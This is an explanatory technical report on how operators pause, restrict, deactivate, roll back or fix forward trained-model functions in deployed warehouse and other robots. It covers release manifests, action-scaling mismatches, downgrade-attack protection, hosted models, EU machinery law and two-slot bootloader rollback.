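# Rolling back and switching off AI functions in deployed robots

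## What an AI-enabled robot function is made of, and the ways to intervene in it

Many robots now do part of their work with trained models instead of hand-written rules. A warehouse robot may use one to choose where to grip a parcel, and a legged inspection robot may use one to place its feet. An AI-enabled function is something a robot does, such as picking or navigating, that depends on a trained model. Suppliers keep changing these models after delivery, usually over a network, and a new version may be worse or less safe than the old one. The operator, meaning the organisation that uses the robot, then needs a way to stop the function, limit it or restore the version that worked. The operator's options, and how fast it can act, depend on the layers of software in the robot and on who controls each of them.

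In an invented example, 40 wheeled robots in one warehouse, each with a single arm, drive to a shelf, pick goods and carry them to a packing station. Overnight, all 40 have gone from version 14 of their picking policy to version 15. As a real counterpart, *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company Nomagic runs a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, in working warehouses. Nomagic says the model halved the number of times people had to step in because of the robot.

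### The layers

A pick begins on the fleet server, a computer that gives jobs to all 40 robots and manages their traffic. VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), a voluntary specification known as VDA 5050 from the German car-industry association, broadly describes this job. Fleet control assigns orders, resolves blockages and sends robots to charge. It can also free certain areas or temporarily change the maximum speed. These are ways to limit a robot without changing its model.

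Cameras, joint encoders (which measure the angle of each joint) and force sensors supply measurements, which the learned policy, a trained model, turns into actions. For an arm, the output is often a short series of target positions rather than motor currents. Conventional motion control, which engineers write and tune by hand, converts these targets into motor commands at a much higher rate. *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026), an account of a robot-learning competition, describes two-armed humanoids on which the learning system produced the targets and a separate control stack translated them into motion the body could carry out. On the four-legged robot in *LoComposition* (2026), the policy runs 50 times a second and the motor loop below it runs 500 times a second, so each policy output covers about ten motor updates.

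Part of the model may run outside the robot. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a Google model with a large component in the cloud, which responds in under 160 milliseconds, and a small decoder on the robot's own computer, which produces the movements. Going from observation to action takes about 250 milliseconds in total. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) describes a newer design with the same division. It combines the delayed output from the cloud with features from the robot's current camera image, so that the robot does not have to wait for the network. A network fault, like a bad update, can leave robots of this type without a working model, so they need a fallback behaviour that relies only on on-board systems.

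The safety controller is a separate, simpler control system that enforces stops and limits regardless of the learned policy's commands. If a laser scanner detects a leg in front of the robot, the safety controller slows or halts the machine without input from the model. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) distinguishes a task loop, which selects skills and checks their results, from a local control loop, which regulates motion, and a protection path, which can limit or block the motors within a specified response time. It also warns that splitting functions into two programs does not make them independent if both run on the same computer, because a power loss or an operating-system crash stops both.

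Factories sometimes put learned components near the safety layer too. The production stack in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) uses a conventional task scheduler and pre-taught motions for repeatable steps, learned controllers for awkward steps such as handling soft parts, and a monitoring module that predicts collisions with people. A learned collision predictor may well reduce risk, but an update can make it worse, as with any other model, so it cannot replace the safety controller.

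Several companies usually share control of these layers. The manufacturer writes the motion control and firmware and designs the safety controller. The integrator, which fits the robots into a particular building, sets up the protective zones and the connections to doors, lifts and conveyors. The operator chooses routes, working hours and tasks. The model supplier controls the trained weights and, if the model runs in the cloud, the service that runs it.

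How the parts are divided among suppliers varies by product. KIT Institute for Material Handling and Logistics' *What is the VDA 5050?* says that fleet control and robots are no longer inseparable, so an operator can buy them from different firms. VDA expressly excludes the division of responsibilities among those firms from its specification. Bear Robotics (2026) says in a press release about its humanoid that it develops hardware, software and AI together, but its platform also accepts other companies' models and relies on Nvidia software to run them.

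Suppose four separate firms fill the four roles in the warehouse with the 40 robots. The operator can then slow the robots down within a minute, but it cannot restore version 14 unless the supplier has left a copy on the robots or will send one.

### Why a retrained model is hard to check

When a programmer changes ordinary software, a colleague can compare the two versions line by line and test the changed part on fixed inputs. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes what is lost when the change comes from retraining. There is no changelog, because retraining shifts many numerical weights at once and a reviewer cannot interpret any of them individually. Engineers have to check the behaviour statistically, over many attempts, and a regression (a loss of performance or safety compared with the earlier version) may appear only once the robot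 is at work.

Statistical checking needs more attempts than people tend to expect. Suppose the supplier tries version 15 on 20 independent picks and all 20 succeed. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of this result is (1 − *f*)²⁰, which stays above 5% until *f* reaches about 14%. Twenty successes out of 20 therefore cannot rule out a robot that fails about one pick in seven.

Comparing two versions is even harder. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, gives an example with 20 trials per policy and an 18-point gap in success rate. Even with that gap, there is more than a one-in-ten chance that the policy with the lower success rate is actually the better one. Another survey, *Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026), estimates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials of each policy, at the conventional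 5% significance level and 80% power.

The differences that matter in a warehouse are finer than that. By the same type of calculation, telling a 2% drop rate from a 3% one takes roughly 3,800 picks with each version. For a test bench with one arm this is a long campaign. Forty robots that each make one pick a minute get through 3,800 picks in about an hour and a half. So the first shift with a new version can easily produce more evidence than all the testing before release, which is a large part of why faults show up in use. (The calculation assumes independent trials, and robot trials that share a set-up or an operator often are not.)

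Version 15 may also be better on average but worse on one kind of packaging. Finding that out requires testing each kind separately, with many attempts for a precise result. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, reports that when the success rate on a single task is near one half, the uncertainty is about 30 percentage points either way after ten attempts and about 10 after a hundred.

Qin and colleagues tested an automatic release gate under these conditions. It compared each retrained skill with the current one on fresh episodes in a simulator. The gate blocked all twelve versions that they had deliberately degraded, though they concede that its calibration nearly guaranteed this. It also rejected 22.5% of the sound versions. When they tested detection after deployment, a monitor that looked for dips in performance caught nine of the twelve regressions. Twelve cases in a simulator are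 thin evidence for any particular rate. But the trade-off should hold more widely, because a gate that judges on few trials can only block more bad releases by also rejecting more good ones.

New versions may also come more often. In *Learning While Deploying* (2026), a fleet of robots works with the current policy, a central learner trains on the experience they record, and the fleet periodically receives the updated policy. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a similar cycle with 96 robots. An operator of such a system would repeatedly have to decide whether to keep the new version.

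### Six actions

An update should install a whole release bundle, which is the model together with all the software, settings and data it needs to behave as it did when its makers tested it. The configuration is the settings and data around the model, such as calibration, maps, speed limits and prompts. The rollback version is the earlier release bundle kept ready to replace the current one. With these terms, the six actions open to the people around a robot are fairly easy to tell apart. The times below are order-of-magnitude estimates for a fleet like the invented one.

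| Action | What changes | How fast it acts | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Hazardous motion halts, whatever software is running | At once, apart from braking time | A person resets the control, then restarts the robot |
| Pause | The function stops for a short time; its software stays the same | Seconds | A command to resume |
| Restrict | The function runs in fewer places, at fewer times, at lower speed or on fewer tasks | Seconds to minutes | A return to the earlier settings |
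| Deactivate | The function goes off and stays off | Seconds | Approval from someone with authority |
| Roll back | The rollback version replaces the current release bundle | Minutes to hours, with checks | Reinstallation of the newer bundle |
| Fix forward | A new release corrects the fault | Days to weeks | A rollback, or yet another release |

On the first morning with version 15, the 40 robots drop more plastic-bagged goods than the day before. The shift supervisor pauses picking. The robots keep driving and charging, version 15 stays installed, and one command would start the arms again.

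A pause sent through a fleet server is only as reliable as the connection. VDA specifies best-effort delivery for its immediate commands, so the messaging layer does not confirm that a command has arrived, and the server has to check the robot's status reports to see whether it took effect. A robot that loses its connection continues its order up to the last point fleet control released. A robot that receives a request to cancel a task may still need time to slow its arm or secure its load, and the Shanghai team state explicitly that cancelling a task is not an emergency stop.

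The emergency stop deals with immediate danger from one robot and doesn't change its software. If an arm swings towards a worker and she presses the button on that robot, it halts, and the other 39 robots are unaffected. When somebody resets and restarts the stopped robot, it still has version 15, with whatever made the arm swing. These robots have wheels and stay upright without power. ISO, the international standards body, is drafting separate safety requirements for industrial robots that need active control to keep their balance.

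If the trouble is confined to bags, the supervisor can restrict picking to boxed goods and leave the bags to people. This keeps most of the fleet's output, but it works only if someone can identify which tasks the fault affects and keep the robots from doing them. Slowing the arms may be more cautious, but it also runs version 15 at a setting its makers may never have tried. The Shanghai team includes controller settings in what a release must keep fixed, because changing one can invalidate earlier timing tests.

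To roll back, the operator or the supplier replaces the version 15 bundle with the version 14 bundle on every affected robot. This is the first action in this example that removes the new model, though it doesn't undo the damage to goods already crushed. Rolling back ordinary software would restore a state known to be good, but Qin and colleagues observe that rolling back a learned skill restores parameters whose competence depends on surroundings that may have changed since training. If the warehouse took on a new line of bagged goods last week, for example, version 14 may drop them as well.

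Deactivation differs from a pause in who can restore the function, though the two may look the same from the warehouse floor because the arms hang still in both cases. Suppose a robot has thrown a glass bottle and nobody can explain why. The operator deactivates picking on all 40 robots, which can still carry goods that people load by hand. Only a person authorized by the operator and its suppliers can turn picking back on, so a supervisor cannot do so to clear a backlog.

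Fixing forward means the supplier trains version 16, perhaps with more examples of bags, then tests and releases it. This can be the only real fix, especially if version 14 had a fault that version 15 was meant to remove. But it is slow, and version 16 carries the same uncertainty as any retrained model, so the fleet needs one of the other actions in the meantime.

In practice, people combine these interventions. The Shanghai team describes a hypothetical fleet of laboratory robots that starts to let caps slip after an update. The engineers halt the rollout, take the affected robots off the scheduler and bring each one to a safe stopping point with its load secure. The rollback itself is a single step, in which they restore the earlier configuration. They then check calibration and make each robot pass a physical test before it returns to work.

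### Why so much of the evidence comes from driverless cars

Little of this becomes public when it happens in a warehouse. A workplace regulator may hear about a serious injury, but only the supplier and its customer hear about a week of dropped parcels. Companies tend to publish good news about their robots, like Nomagic's figure on interventions, and the academic measurements come mostly from simulators and laboratories.

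Cars are different because of recall law. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect, including a software defect, in vehicles on US roads must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator. The agency publishes these reports, which describe the defect, the remedy and the events that led to the recall decision, with dates. For a driverless car, the report can show how a company noticed a fault in a learned system and what it did next.

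The comparison between robots and driverless cars also has a technical basis. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides robots into four layers: physical parts, system software, algorithms, and cloud services with over-the-air updates. It then applies the same layers to connected driverless cars, where steering and brakes take the place of the robot's arm and remote updates arrive in much the same way.

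The filings are still a skewed sample. They cover only faults that a company or the regulator classed as safety defects, so a version withdrawn after an hour for poor performance may never appear. Manufacturers also write the filings themselves, with the regulator and possible lawsuits in mind.

A robotaxi that stops in a live lane can cause a crash or block an ambulance, and nobody can clear the road around it first. A warehouse operator can close an aisle, keep untrained people out and send a technician on foot. But a warehouse robot's arm may be holding something heavy or fragile when its model shuts off, a problem that a car carrying passengers does not have in the same form. The biggest difference is in who can withdraw a release. A robotaxi company often develops the driving software and runs the fleet itself, so it can withdraw a release alone, while the warehouse with the 40 robots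 may need four firms to agree.

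## What must be kept so that an earlier version can be restored

Even if the warehouse's four firms agree to go back to version 14, one of them must still have a copy that will run. The trained weights alone are not enough, because a model's output passes through several other pieces of software and data before a motor turns, and the update to version 15 may have changed any of them. The version 14 release bundle has to contain all of these pieces, or at least identify the exact ones it needs.

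### The parts of a release bundle

| Part | What it does | What goes wrong if it is missing or comes from another version |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold the numbers that training produced | Without them there is no version 14 |
| Input and action scaling | Converts sensor readings into the model's units, and its outputs back into physical ones | The arm moves too far, too little or the wrong way |
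| Prompts | Give the model fixed instructions with each task | The model does the task differently, or does another task |
| Calibration | Records where each camera and joint really sits | The gripper closes beside the item |
| Maps | Show shelves, aisles and closed areas | The robot drives to a shelf that has moved |
| Speed and force limits | Cap how fast the arm moves and how hard it grips | The gripper crushes goods, or drops them |
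| Compiled inference engine | Runs the model on one type of processor | The model does not load |
| Drivers | Connect cameras and other sensors to the software | Images arrive rotated, cropped or late |
| Firmware | Runs inside the motor controllers and the gripper | Motors respond differently to the same command |
| Hashes and signatures | Show that files are unaltered and who approved them | Nobody can tell a damaged or forged copy from a real one |

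A missing part is usually easy to notice, because the model does not load and the arm stays still. The compiled engine can cause this even when all the old files are on the disk. Developers often build engines for NVIDIA processors with the company's TensorRT software. According to NVIDIA's *Engine Compatibility*, an engine works by default only with the TensorRT version that built it. TensorRT writes that version number into the engine file and checks it at loading, as NVIDIA's *Advanced Topics* describes. So if the update to version 15 also moved the robots from TensorRT 10 to TensorRT 11, version 14's engine may not load until somebody rebuilds it. The supplier can avoid this by switching on compatibility with later TensorRT versions when it builds the version 14 engine, before it knows whether anyone will want to go back. This option does not allow an engine built with TensorRT 11 to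 run on TensorRT 10.

A mismatched part can be worse than a missing one, because the robot may still run. Suppose version 14 is designed to send the arm ten small displacements a second but runs with version 15's control software, which requests twenty. Each displacement is as long as before, so the arm moves twice as fast.

A mismatch between prompts and weights can be harder to notice. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) describes a robot policy that moved differently when the same task was spelled out more explicitly. The researchers edited the weights so that the original wording would produce the motion that the explicit wording had produced. If a supplier did this for version 15 and shortened the prompt to match, restoring only the weights of version 14 would pair them with a short prompt that does not produce the intended motion.

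*Backward compatibility*, a guide to Hugging Face's open-source robot-learning library LeRobot, documents a calibration mismatch. A redesign moved the zero position of two arm models from fully extended to the middle of each joint's range. For the joint that lifts the shoulder, zero shifted by 90 degrees and the direction of rotation reversed, so a command of 30 degrees from an old policy must now be converted to −(30 − 90) = 60 degrees. Hugging Face warns that old recordings replay incorrectly without this conversion, and that models trained on them need both their inputs and their outputs converted.

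### Old weights with new action scaling

A learned policy often does not output millimetres. Before training, engineers convert each motion to a standard range, so that motions from different tasks and robots become comparable. When the robot runs, its software converts the model's output back. *Transferring Vision-Language-Action Models to Industry Applications* (2025) describes both conversions and several ways to do them. One method takes the 1st and 99th percentiles of the motions in the training data as the ends of the range, which keeps rare extremes from stretching it. For a model output *z*, the conversion back is then

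physical action = low + *z* × (high − low),

where *low* and *high* are the two percentiles.

These two numbers are often stored in a different file from the weights. *VLA Foundry* (2026), a training framework, writes them to stats.json beside the training data. LeRobot used to keep them inside the weights, but Hugging Face has moved them into separate components and supplies a script that extracts them from older models.

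Retraining can also change the numbers. Physical Intelligence, which developed the robot model pi0, says in its guide *Normalization statistics* that engineers who adapt one of its models to new data have to choose between reusing the old statistics and computing new ones. *FAN* (2026) found that too narrow or too broad a range made later tasks harder for a policy to learn. A supplier that adds tasks to a model therefore has a good reason to change the model's scaling.

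Suppose the vertical motions in version 14's training data ranged from 20 mm downward to 20 mm upward per step. For version 15, the supplier added picks from deep bins, which widened the range to 50 mm downward and 30 mm upward. An engineer restores version 14's weights but overlooks the scaling file.

| Model output *z* | Motion with version 14 scaling | Motion with version 15 scaling |
|---|---|---|
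| 0.25 | 10 mm down | 30 mm down |
| 0.50 | None | 10 mm down |
| 0.60 | 4 mm up | 2 mm down |
| 0.75 | 10 mm up | 10 mm up |
| 1.00 | 20 mm up | 30 mm up |

When the policy outputs 0.5 to keep the gripper at its present height, the gripper sinks by 10 mm in each step. At ten steps a second, it sinks 10 cm in one second if the output stays the same. The policy may detect the drop through its camera and raise its output, but an output of 0.6, which used to lift the gripper slightly, still lowers it. *Direction-Scale Decomposition in Action Representation* (2026) describes the same reversal of direction when a model reuses motions learned from one dataset with another dataset's scaling.

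The safety controller might not stop this arm, because 10 cm per second is an ordinary speed. A check of the weights file would pass, because the weights are correct.

Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, tested this type of mistake in LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. He converted recorded demonstrations into normalised actions, decoded them with either the correct scaling or the scaling of a related dataset, and replayed them from the same starting positions. In one group of tasks, 28 demonstrations succeeded with the correct scaling, and only 2 of those succeeded with the wrong one. In another group, successes fell from 26 to 0. Moving the scaling values only a quarter of the way towards the wrong ones cut successes in the first group from 28 to 17.

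No learned model ran in these tests, so nothing could detect and correct the error. A working policy might recover from some of the displacement, and Tai does not claim that his figures predict failure rates on real robots. But the tests isolate the cause well, since only the scaling differed between the successful and failed replays.

Tai also proposes a check that needs neither the model nor the robot. An engineer decodes a sample of normalised actions with both the intended scaling file and the installed one, then measures the difference. A large difference means the robot would not run the policy that the supplier tested. A small difference rules out a problem with the scaling file, but other parts of the bundle could still be wrong.

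### A manifest for version 14

A manifest is a file that lists what a release bundle contains and needs. Tai argues that it should cover everything that affects how a model's output becomes motion, including the action format, the gripper convention, the control rate and how long the robot holds each action. The example below follows that advice and adds what the warehouse would need to restore the version on working robots. The values are invented and the hashes shortened.

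```
release:            picking-14
approved:           18 August 2026, supplier and operator
rollback version:   picking-13
hardware:           arm revision C, gripper G2, wrist camera K1

weights:            picking-14.weights     sha256 9c41...e07a
action scaling:     scaling-14.json        sha256 51d8...b3c2
  vertical axis:    -20 mm to +20 mm per step
  gripper:          not scaled; 0 = open, 1 = closed
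action format:      7 values, relative to current position
control rate:       10 actions per second, each held 100 ms
image input:        wrist camera, 640 x 480, upright
prompt:             prompt-14.txt          sha256 e6f0...1d94

engine:             picking-14.engine      sha256 07ab...c518
  built with:       TensorRT 10, later versions enabled
drivers:            camera 3.2
firmware:           arm 5.14, gripper 2.8

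calibration:        format 3; latest values for each robot
map:                format 2; current site map
limits:             arm 0.8 m/s, grip 25 N; site limits if lower
pick records:       format 6

not approved with:  gripper G3
test record:        report 14-C, boxed and bagged goods
signature:          supplier key 2026-A, over this whole file
```

A hash is a short value computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the hash. Separate hashes can show that the scaling file and the weights are each undamaged, but not that they belong together. The supplier therefore signs the whole manifest, and the robot accepts only the combination of files that the manifest lists.

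The calibration, map and limits entries do not require an exact return to the August settings. If a technician has replaced a camera on one robot since then, that robot needs its new calibration values, in a format that version 14 can read. The limits need even more care. Suppose the operator reduced the arm's speed limit after an injury in September. Restoring every August setting would undo that protection, so the manifest includes an instruction to keep the reduced limit.

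A manifest can also include the information people need to decide on a release. *RoboLineage* (2026), a system for tracking robot policies and their data across versions, produces a deployment ticket with the supporting evidence, blocking risks, rollback target and required approvals. It records the hashes of the policy and of a frozen list of its training data. The system makes recommendations and keeps records, but leaves the switching to the laboratory's own approved tools.

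Keeping earlier versions takes a modest amount of storage. A model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 GB at 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter. A robot that holds the current version, one rollback version and a newly downloaded release needs about 42 GB for the weights, and compiled engines can add a similar amount if they use the same precision. A smaller model, such as the 0.77-billion-parameter EVO1 policy in Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0*, would take about 1.5 GB per copy at that precision.

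The time needed to download a missing copy is a better reason to store one on each robot. If forty robots each download 14 GB over a shared connection of 100 megabits per second, the 560 GB takes more than 12 hours, even with no other traffic. A copy on a server in the warehouse would shorten that, but a robot with its own copy can be restored without the network.

Keeping one earlier version may not be enough. If version 14 introduces a fault that makes the robot crush bags, and nobody notices until version 15 is running, both versions on the robot have the fault. A fleet that gets weekly releases and keeps only one earlier version can go back only one week, which is little time to notice a rare fault.

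### What has moved on since the update

The files can be restored exactly, but the robot and its building may have changed since the earlier version last ran. For example, maintenance staff may have fitted a new gripper to 12 of the 40 robots since the update. Version 14 has never controlled that gripper, whose fingers look different in the wrist camera. The manifest excludes this combination, so the operator can roll back the other 28 robots but must either keep picking switched off on the 12 or refit their old grippers.

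Data formats can change too. Trossen Robotics' *Updates & Changelog* describes a new format for recordings from the company's robot arms, which stores joint angles in radians and drops an earlier scaling factor for the gripper. The new format is incompatible with the old one, so users have to convert their existing datasets. Restoring an old policy creates the opposite problem, because old software then has to read data that newer software wrote. If version 15 has added a week of notes about awkward items to a shared database in a new format, version 14 may ignore the notes, misread them or crash.

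In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) proposes a recovery package for software agents that change their own prompts, memories and tools. It includes the prior configuration, the versions of connected tools, information on whether the old version can read the current memory, and any steps needed to convert data back. If an update changes stored memory, the team may need either a snapshot from before the update or a reversible conversion. Lonkar based the proposal on general engineering reasoning and did not test it on a working agent. It applies quite directly to robots, because a fleet server also keeps orders, item records and settings across releases.

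Restoring data from a snapshot loses whatever the robots recorded after it was taken, possibly including the evidence of what went wrong. A reverse conversion keeps the newer records, but someone has to write and test it before the update goes out. In either case, the operator should first save the logs from version 15 somewhere the rollback cannot change or delete them.

### What manufacturers let their customers restore

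Manufacturers' manuals show that this preparation often has to be done before an update. The rules below cover the machines' ordinary system software, and none of the manuals mentions learned policies, so the rules are evidence only about the software underneath the model.

Universal Robots, a maker of industrial arms, distinguishes downgrading from restoring a backup. To downgrade, a user installs an older update package over the current software. To restore, the user brings back a saved image of the whole system. In *Downgrading vs. Restoring System Backup*, the company tells users not to downgrade once they have installed version 5.8 or later of PolyScope, its control software. A user who then needs a version older than 5.8 has to restore an old system backup, which is possible only if they kept one. The backup takes about 4 GB.

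The company also forbids going back to software from before the robot's manufacturing date. It gives no reason, but the rule probably exists because older software lacks support for newer parts. In a mixed fleet, robots bought last month may therefore be unable to run the system software that version 14 needs, although older robots of the same model can.

The second edition of Universal Robots' *Downgrading vs. Restoring System Backup* warns that users lose all changes made after the upgrade. It also covers PolyScope X, a separate software platform that has no backup feature. Users can export their programs to a USB drive before updating, but those programs alone cannot restore the underlying system.

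Doosan Robotics, another maker of industrial arms, automates more of the process. Its *Robot Update and Restore* explains that each update made through the update function adds an entry to a list of versions that an administrator can restore. The system also rolls back if an update fails partway. But a factory reset deletes the restore points, so a technician who tries one first on a malfunctioning controller may lose the better remedy of restoring an earlier version.

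John Deere's farm machine displays have a rollback screen that lets users reinstall the previously installed version. If that version is older than the current one, installing it erases the recorded data, so Deere directs users to export the data first. In the warehouse, a similar erasure would delete the pick records that show which bags version 15 dropped.

Opentrons' *Downgrading the Robot* tells owners of the OT-2, a laboratory robot that handles liquid samples, to downgrade only when the company's support staff direct them to. The robot can run protocols, the files that describe each experiment, only if the desktop app is the same version as the robot's software. Users who downgrade from version 26.06 or later to 9.0 or earlier must also move these files by hand, because the two versions of the app keep them in different folders. The task is small, but a laboratory that learns of it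 only during a failure will have no protocols to run on the downgraded robot until it moves the files.

An operator that relied only on such features could easily end up without a copy of version 14. A 14 GB model would not fit in a 4 GB system backup, and a learned policy may run on a separate computer that the arm's backup does not cover. The operator has to ask the model supplier and the robot manufacturer separately what each saves.

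### Old versions and old security holes

In *OTA Software Updates Need to Be Reversible*, Abuelsamid (2024) argues for rollback with the example of a Tesla owner in Halifax, Canada, who had used the Summon feature for more than four years to move his car in and out of a driveway too narrow to open the doors. After an update, the car mostly refused to move because it detected the walls, and he apparently had no way to get the earlier version back. Abuelsamid also gives the main reason companies block rollback, which is a serious argument against allowing it in robots at all. If an update closes a security hole, anyone who can reinstall the older software can open it again.

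Suppose version 15 also repaired a flaw in the robots' remote-support service. An attacker who reaches the update system can send the robots version 14, which they accept because it carries the supplier's genuine signature, and then enter through the old flaw. Security engineers call this a downgrade attack. A legitimate rollback to version 14 also reopens the flaw on all 40 robots, so an attacker no longer needs to install the old version himself. The more exactly the rollback restores version 14, the more certain it is to restore the flaw.

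Suppliers can block unauthorised downgrades and still allow authorised ones. Each robot stores in protected memory the lowest version number it may install, and rejects anything lower. To roll back below that number, the operator needs both the old release and a signed permission that specifies the robot, the version and an expiry date. An attacker who has only the old release therefore can't install it. However, somebody with the signing key must be available whenever a fault appears, including at night and on weekends. The supplier could instead issue a permission for an earlier version in advance with every update, but the operator would then have to guard it, because anyone who stole it could use it too.

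A revocation list is more selective. The supplier signs a list of releases that robots must no longer run, and leaves older releases available if they have no serious known flaw. Version 13 might be on the list while version 14 is not. The weak point is delivery, because a robot that has been offline, or whose connection an attacker controls, may still have an outdated list. The operator should also watch what the supplier adds, because if the rollback version goes on the list, the fleet can no longer roll back, even though every file is still on the disk.

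The supplier can also release the old behaviour as a new version. It combines version 14's weights, scaling and prompt with the current, repaired system software, tests the combination and signs it as version 16. The downgrade block allows the update because the version number is higher, and the vulnerability in the remote-support service stays fixed. Under the definitions used here, this is a fix forward because the bundle is new, even though its picking behaviour is meant to match version 14's.

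Re-signing is the best of these answers where security matters, but it is slow if the supplier starts only after a fault appears. Either the old engine must run with the newer software or the supplier must rebuild it, and in both cases the supplier should test picking again. A sensible supplier would prepare the re-signed bundle when it releases version 15, while its engineers still have both versions on the test bench. NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works* warns against loading engine files from any source that the user does not control from end to end. This warning still applies to the older engines that NVIDIA supports, so a copy found on a former contractor's drive cannot replace one kept in a protected archive.

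### When the supplier hosts the model

All of this assumes that somebody can supply a copy of the model. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the supplier's servers, and the robot may hold only a small decoder, as with the Gemini Robotics model. If the supplier retires version 14's cloud model, the operator still has the decoder, the prompt, the calibration and the map, but can no longer run the model they belong to. The decoder may not work with version 15's cloud model, because it was trained to work with the older model's output.

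The operator also loses a way to investigate failures. With a stored copy, an engineer can give the camera images from a failed pick to both versions and see whether version 14 would have gripped the bag differently. Once version 14 is retired, the engineer can only compare old records with new ones, and the goods on the shelves have probably changed.

A hosted model can change without an update to the robot. If the robot's settings refer to the supplier's "latest" picking model, the supplier can replace that model overnight, and every file on the robot will have the same hash as the day before. The manifest should refer to a fixed version instead. Even then, the operator has to trust the supplier to keep that version unchanged, because the operator cannot hash weights it never receives.

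Contracts can deal with part of this. The supplier can promise to keep the previous version running for a set period after each release and to give notice before retiring one. It can also place a copy with a third party, which would release it to the operator if the supplier closed. That copy is useful only if the operator has the right to run the model and computers that can do so. An operator without any such arrangement should not list rollback among its options. If version 15 fails, the operator can pause, restrict or deactivate picking while it waits for a fix.

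### What EU law requires a machine to record

Annex III of the European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), contains the safety requirements that a machine's design must meet. Under point 1.1.9, a machine must identify the installed software it needs to operate safely and be able to provide that information at all times in an easily accessible form. It must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not, and of any change to the software or its configuration. Manufacturers must identify the software and data that are critical for compliance and protect them against accidental or deliberate corruption.

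For a rollback, these records show what was on the robot before the update. The reference to configuration is particularly useful, because a changed scaling file or speed limit can alter a robot's behaviour even if its weights stay the same. The duty plainly covers the safety controller's software, but it is less clear how much of a picking bundle it covers. A manufacturer could argue that the robot does not need its picking prompt to operate safely.

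Point 1.2.1(f) requires a log of interventions and of the safety software versions uploaded after the machine went on the market or into service. The log must remain available for five years after each upload, and it serves only to demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The Regulation defines "safety function" and "safety component" but not "safety software". The term probably covers a learned collision predictor if people's protection depends on it, but probably not a picking policy with no protective role.

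A five-year log of versions records which software was installed and when, but does not store the software itself. An entry might show that safety software 4.2 replaced 4.1 at 02:10 on 3 October. If the supplier deletes 4.1 the next day, the log is still complete, but nobody can reinstall 4.1. Neither point obliges the manufacturer to keep old releases or provide them to the operator, so an operator that wants them has to write this into its contracts.

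The same part of the Annex adds requirements for machines with "self-evolving" behaviour that operate with some autonomy. If software performs their safety functions, these machines must record data on the software's safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for one year. It must also be possible at all times to correct these machines to keep them safe. Restoring an earlier version could be one way to do this, but the text does not require it, and a manufacturer could issue a new release instead.

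## How a robot switches back to the earlier version

A robot with a complete version 14 bundle on its disk still needs a way to switch to it. The method has to work even if version 15 prevents the main computer from starting, because the robot can't receive commands in that state. Makers of devices with built-in computers commonly solve this by keeping two copies of the system software.

### A two-slot update, step by step

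The *Integration* guide for RAUC, an open-source updater for Linux devices, describes storage with two areas of equal size, called slots. In the warehouse robots, slot A holds the running system with version 14, and slot B is idle. The bootloader, a small program that runs first when the computer powers up, selects which slot to start. The supplier must plan this layout before delivery, because changing it on robots in service is hard and sometimes impossible.

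An update to version 15 then goes as follows.

1. The updater checks that the release has a valid signature and suits this type of robot. It should do this before it writes anything, so that a forged release never reaches the slot.
2. It writes version 15 into slot B. Version 14 keeps running from slot A, so the robot can go on picking.
3. It sets the bootloader to try slot B first and allows that slot three attempts.
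4. The robot restarts. The bootloader reduces slot B's count from three to two, then starts version 15.
5. The new system runs its health checks.
6. If the checks pass, the updater marks slot B as good and resets its count to three. If slot B uses up its attempts without passing, the bootloader goes back to slot A.

RAUC allows three boot attempts by default, though its example for one common bootloader allows only one. Carmakers also install updates in the background. *Requirements on Firmware Over-The-Air* (2021), from the car software standards consortium AUTOSAR, requires a car's control units to store a new image while the current one runs, so the car is out of use for less time.

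The bootloader handles the switch back because the updater itself may be broken. HERE's *Rollbacks* explains that a vehicle updater relies on a lot of other software, any of which a bad update can damage. To protect the attempt count, RAUC's guide recommends storing it outside the areas that updates overwrite. With the U-Boot bootloader, it also recommends storing two copies, so that a power cut during a write leaves one intact.

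Suppose the update to version 15 includes a faulty camera driver that freezes the computer during start-up.

| Start | Slot tried | Attempts left for slot B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 2 | Computer freezes, then restarts |
| 2 | B | 1 | Computer freezes, then restarts |
| 3 | B | 0 | Computer freezes, then restarts |
| 4 | A | 0 | Version 14 starts |

A frozen computer can restart on its own only if it has a watchdog, a timer that resets the computer unless working software keeps postponing the reset. Without one, this robot would stay frozen at the first start with two attempts unused. PHYTEC's *RAUC Update & Device Management Manual*, written for the company's industrial computer modules, says that the hardware watchdog is off by default, so a robot maker has to turn it on.

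Slot A can fail too, perhaps because the disk is damaged. U-Boot's *RAUC Bootmeth* describes an option that resets every slot's count once all have reached zero. The robot then keeps trying to start instead of stopping in the bootloader, which helps if the cause was temporary.

### What the automatic return can and cannot catch

The automatic return can rescue a robot that will not start, such as the one with the frozen computer. It can also rescue a robot that starts but fails its self-check, if the check is thorough enough. RAUC's guide suggests marking a slot as good only after all the relevant services have started. This is a weak check for a picking robot, because every service can start normally with the wrong scaling file.

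A better check would load the model, give it stored camera images and compare the resulting motions with recorded ones. It should compare them in millimetres, after the scaling step. If an image should produce no vertical motion but the result is 10 mm down, the robot fails the check before its arm moves. The check should also confirm that the installed files match the manifest and that live camera images arrive upright and on time.

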